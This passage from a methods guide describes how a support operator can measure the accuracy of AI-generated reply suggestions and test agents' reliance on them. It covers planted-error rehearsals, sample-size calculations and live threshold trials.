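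If 80% of 400 randomly chosen suggestions are correct, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. Choosing a display threshold requires measuring accuracy at each confidence level, and a sample of 100 suggestions at one level gives a margin of about 8 points. Two experts should independently score some of the same suggestions. If they often disagree, the policy may be unclear, and agents can't be expected to spot the errors either. The experts should also note how to fix each error and how long the fix would take.

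### Rehearsing with planted errors

The operator can then test how agents respond to wrong suggestions without harming customers. In a replayed chat, agents see a past customer's messages one at a time and decide what to do. Replaying chats is cheap, but the customer's next message may not fit the agent's reply. A role-player can react to what the agent writes and mention a missing fact if asked, but needs a script and has to be paid.

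Planted errors should come from the mistakes experts found in the sample, in roughly the same proportions. An operator that planted only the most plausible errors, as Gosciak and colleagues did, would probably overestimate the harm from its own model.

The operator should randomly assign agents to groups whose suggestions are right, say, 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, and to a group with no suggestions. It should do this separately for new and experienced agents, because their thresholds may differ. Each chat should come with a correct suggestion for some agents, a wrong one for others and none for the rest. The operator can then measure agents' accuracy without suggestions, after correct ones and after wrong ones on the same chats, and use the earlier formula to calculate the break-even accuracy for correctness.

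The test needs several accuracy levels because agents may check less when suggestions are usually right. If agents accept 50% of wrong suggestions in the group with 60% accuracy and 70% in the group with 90% accuracy, a formula based on one group will mislead when applied to the other. In that case, the operator can more safely plot each group's correctness against its suggestion accuracy and find where the line crosses the result for agents without suggestions. The operator can do the same for handling time after adding the time needed to repair each error.

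Agents in the test should also be as busy as on a normal shift, because people rely more on bad advice when they have other work. Oshrat and colleagues' placeholder customers are an easy way to create this workload.

### How many agents the rehearsal needs

Suppose agents accept 40% of wrong suggestions and the operator wants to know whether a new display lowers this to 30%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, the number of planted errors per group is

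(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353

This calculation treats every decision as independent, but an agent who is careless once is more likely to be careless again. If each agent sees m errors and the correlation between one agent's decisions is r, the required number of planted errors grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With ten errors per agent and a correlation of 0.1, that factor is 1.9. Each group then needs about 670 planted errors, or 68 agents seeing ten each.

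Showing each agent more errors helps less than adding agents. With 20 errors per agent, each group still needs 52 agents. Showing more errors also takes longer, especially when accuracy is high. An agent has to see 100 suggestions to encounter ten errors at 90% accuracy, but only 25 at 60%. A small support centre with 20 agents per group and ten errors per agent could reliably detect only a large drop, from 40% to about 22%.

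The break-even accuracy is harder to estimate. The 69% in the earlier example depends on how accurate agents are without a suggestion, after a correct one and after a wrong one. If each of these three figures were estimated from the equivalent of 353 independent answers, the 95% confidence interval for the break-even accuracy would be roughly 61% to 77%. More than four-fifths of the uncertainty comes from the figure for agents without a suggestion, so that group should be the largest.

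### Testing thresholds on live contacts

A rehearsal can't show how often customers come back, so the operator should follow it with a live trial that uses the model's real suggestions, with no planted errors. If break-even accuracy in the rehearsal is about 70%, the operator might show one group of agents only suggestions with at least a 60% chance of being right, raise that minimum to 70% and 80% for two other groups, and show a fourth group no suggestions.

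Wang and colleagues' Alibaba experiment is a good model for the design. Alibaba assigned agents to conditions by employee number. Assigning individual chats instead would have let agents carry habits from one condition into the other. The researchers had 14 days of data from before the trial and checked that the groups were similar on 14 measures, including speed, ratings and the number of chats open at once. Their estimates allowed for similarities among chats handled by the same agent. They also counted repeat contacts. Ratings alone would have been a weak measure of quality because customers rated only 17% of chats.

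The operator should compare all contacts in each group, including those where no suggestion appeared. With a high threshold, suggestions tend to appear on easy contacts, so agents will look fast on those contacts even if the suggestions don't speed them up. The operator should also trace refund reversals, corrected addresses and other repairs back to the original contact, even if a different employee made them. Experts who don't know which group an agent was in can review a random sample of closed cases for unnoticed errors.

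Detecting a small change in the rate of repeat contacts takes a lot of data. At Alibaba, 43% of chats led to another contact within seven days. Detecting a rise to 44% would take about 39,000 chats per group, before allowing for similarity between chats handled by the same agent. Such a rise would add less than 2 seconds of work per original chat, but some of the additional customers who had to make contact again may have lost money. The operator should therefore decide in advance what rate of serious errors would stop the trial.

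### What can distort the results

Agents may overuse a new tool out of curiosity or ignore it until they get used to it. In Ni and colleagues' experiment at Alibaba, agents' use of suggestions grew over the four weeks, so a one-week trial would have given a different result. Reporting results by week shows such changes. If the operator plans to leave out the first weeks, it should say so before seeing the data.

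Agents can retain what they learn from the tool long after its novelty wears off, so those who have already learned from it, like the agents Brynjolfsson and colleagues observed during outages, make a poor no-suggestion group. Agents without the tool can also pick up its answers from colleagues, which makes the tool look less useful than it is. Alibaba gave its AI to all agents the day after the 17-day trial ended, which left no comparison group for measuring longer-term effects. Keeping a small group without suggestions for several months would avoid this.

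A supplier may update the model during a trial. The operator should keep one version throughout, or at least record which version produced each suggestion, and have experts score a new sample after any change. After the trial, the operator could adjust the display threshold continuously, as Noorani and colleagues did with the thresholds in their counting experiment. If the target error rate is 5%, each error moves the threshold 19 small steps towards caution and each case without an error moves it one step back, so the threshold settles when one case in 20 is an error. The method requires the right answer for each case it uses, so in support it could use only the cases that experts review.

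Agents who know they are being tested may check suggestions more carefully than usual, or less carefully because no real customer will suffer. They should know that they are in a study and that some suggestions will be wrong, but not how many. The operator can then compare the share of wrong suggestions that agents accept in the rehearsal with the share that experts find they accepted in the live trial. If agents accept 20% of wrong suggestions in the rehearsal and 40% in live work, and each accepted error takes 180 seconds to repair, the break-even accuracy for time is about 75%, not the 61% estimated from the rehearsal.
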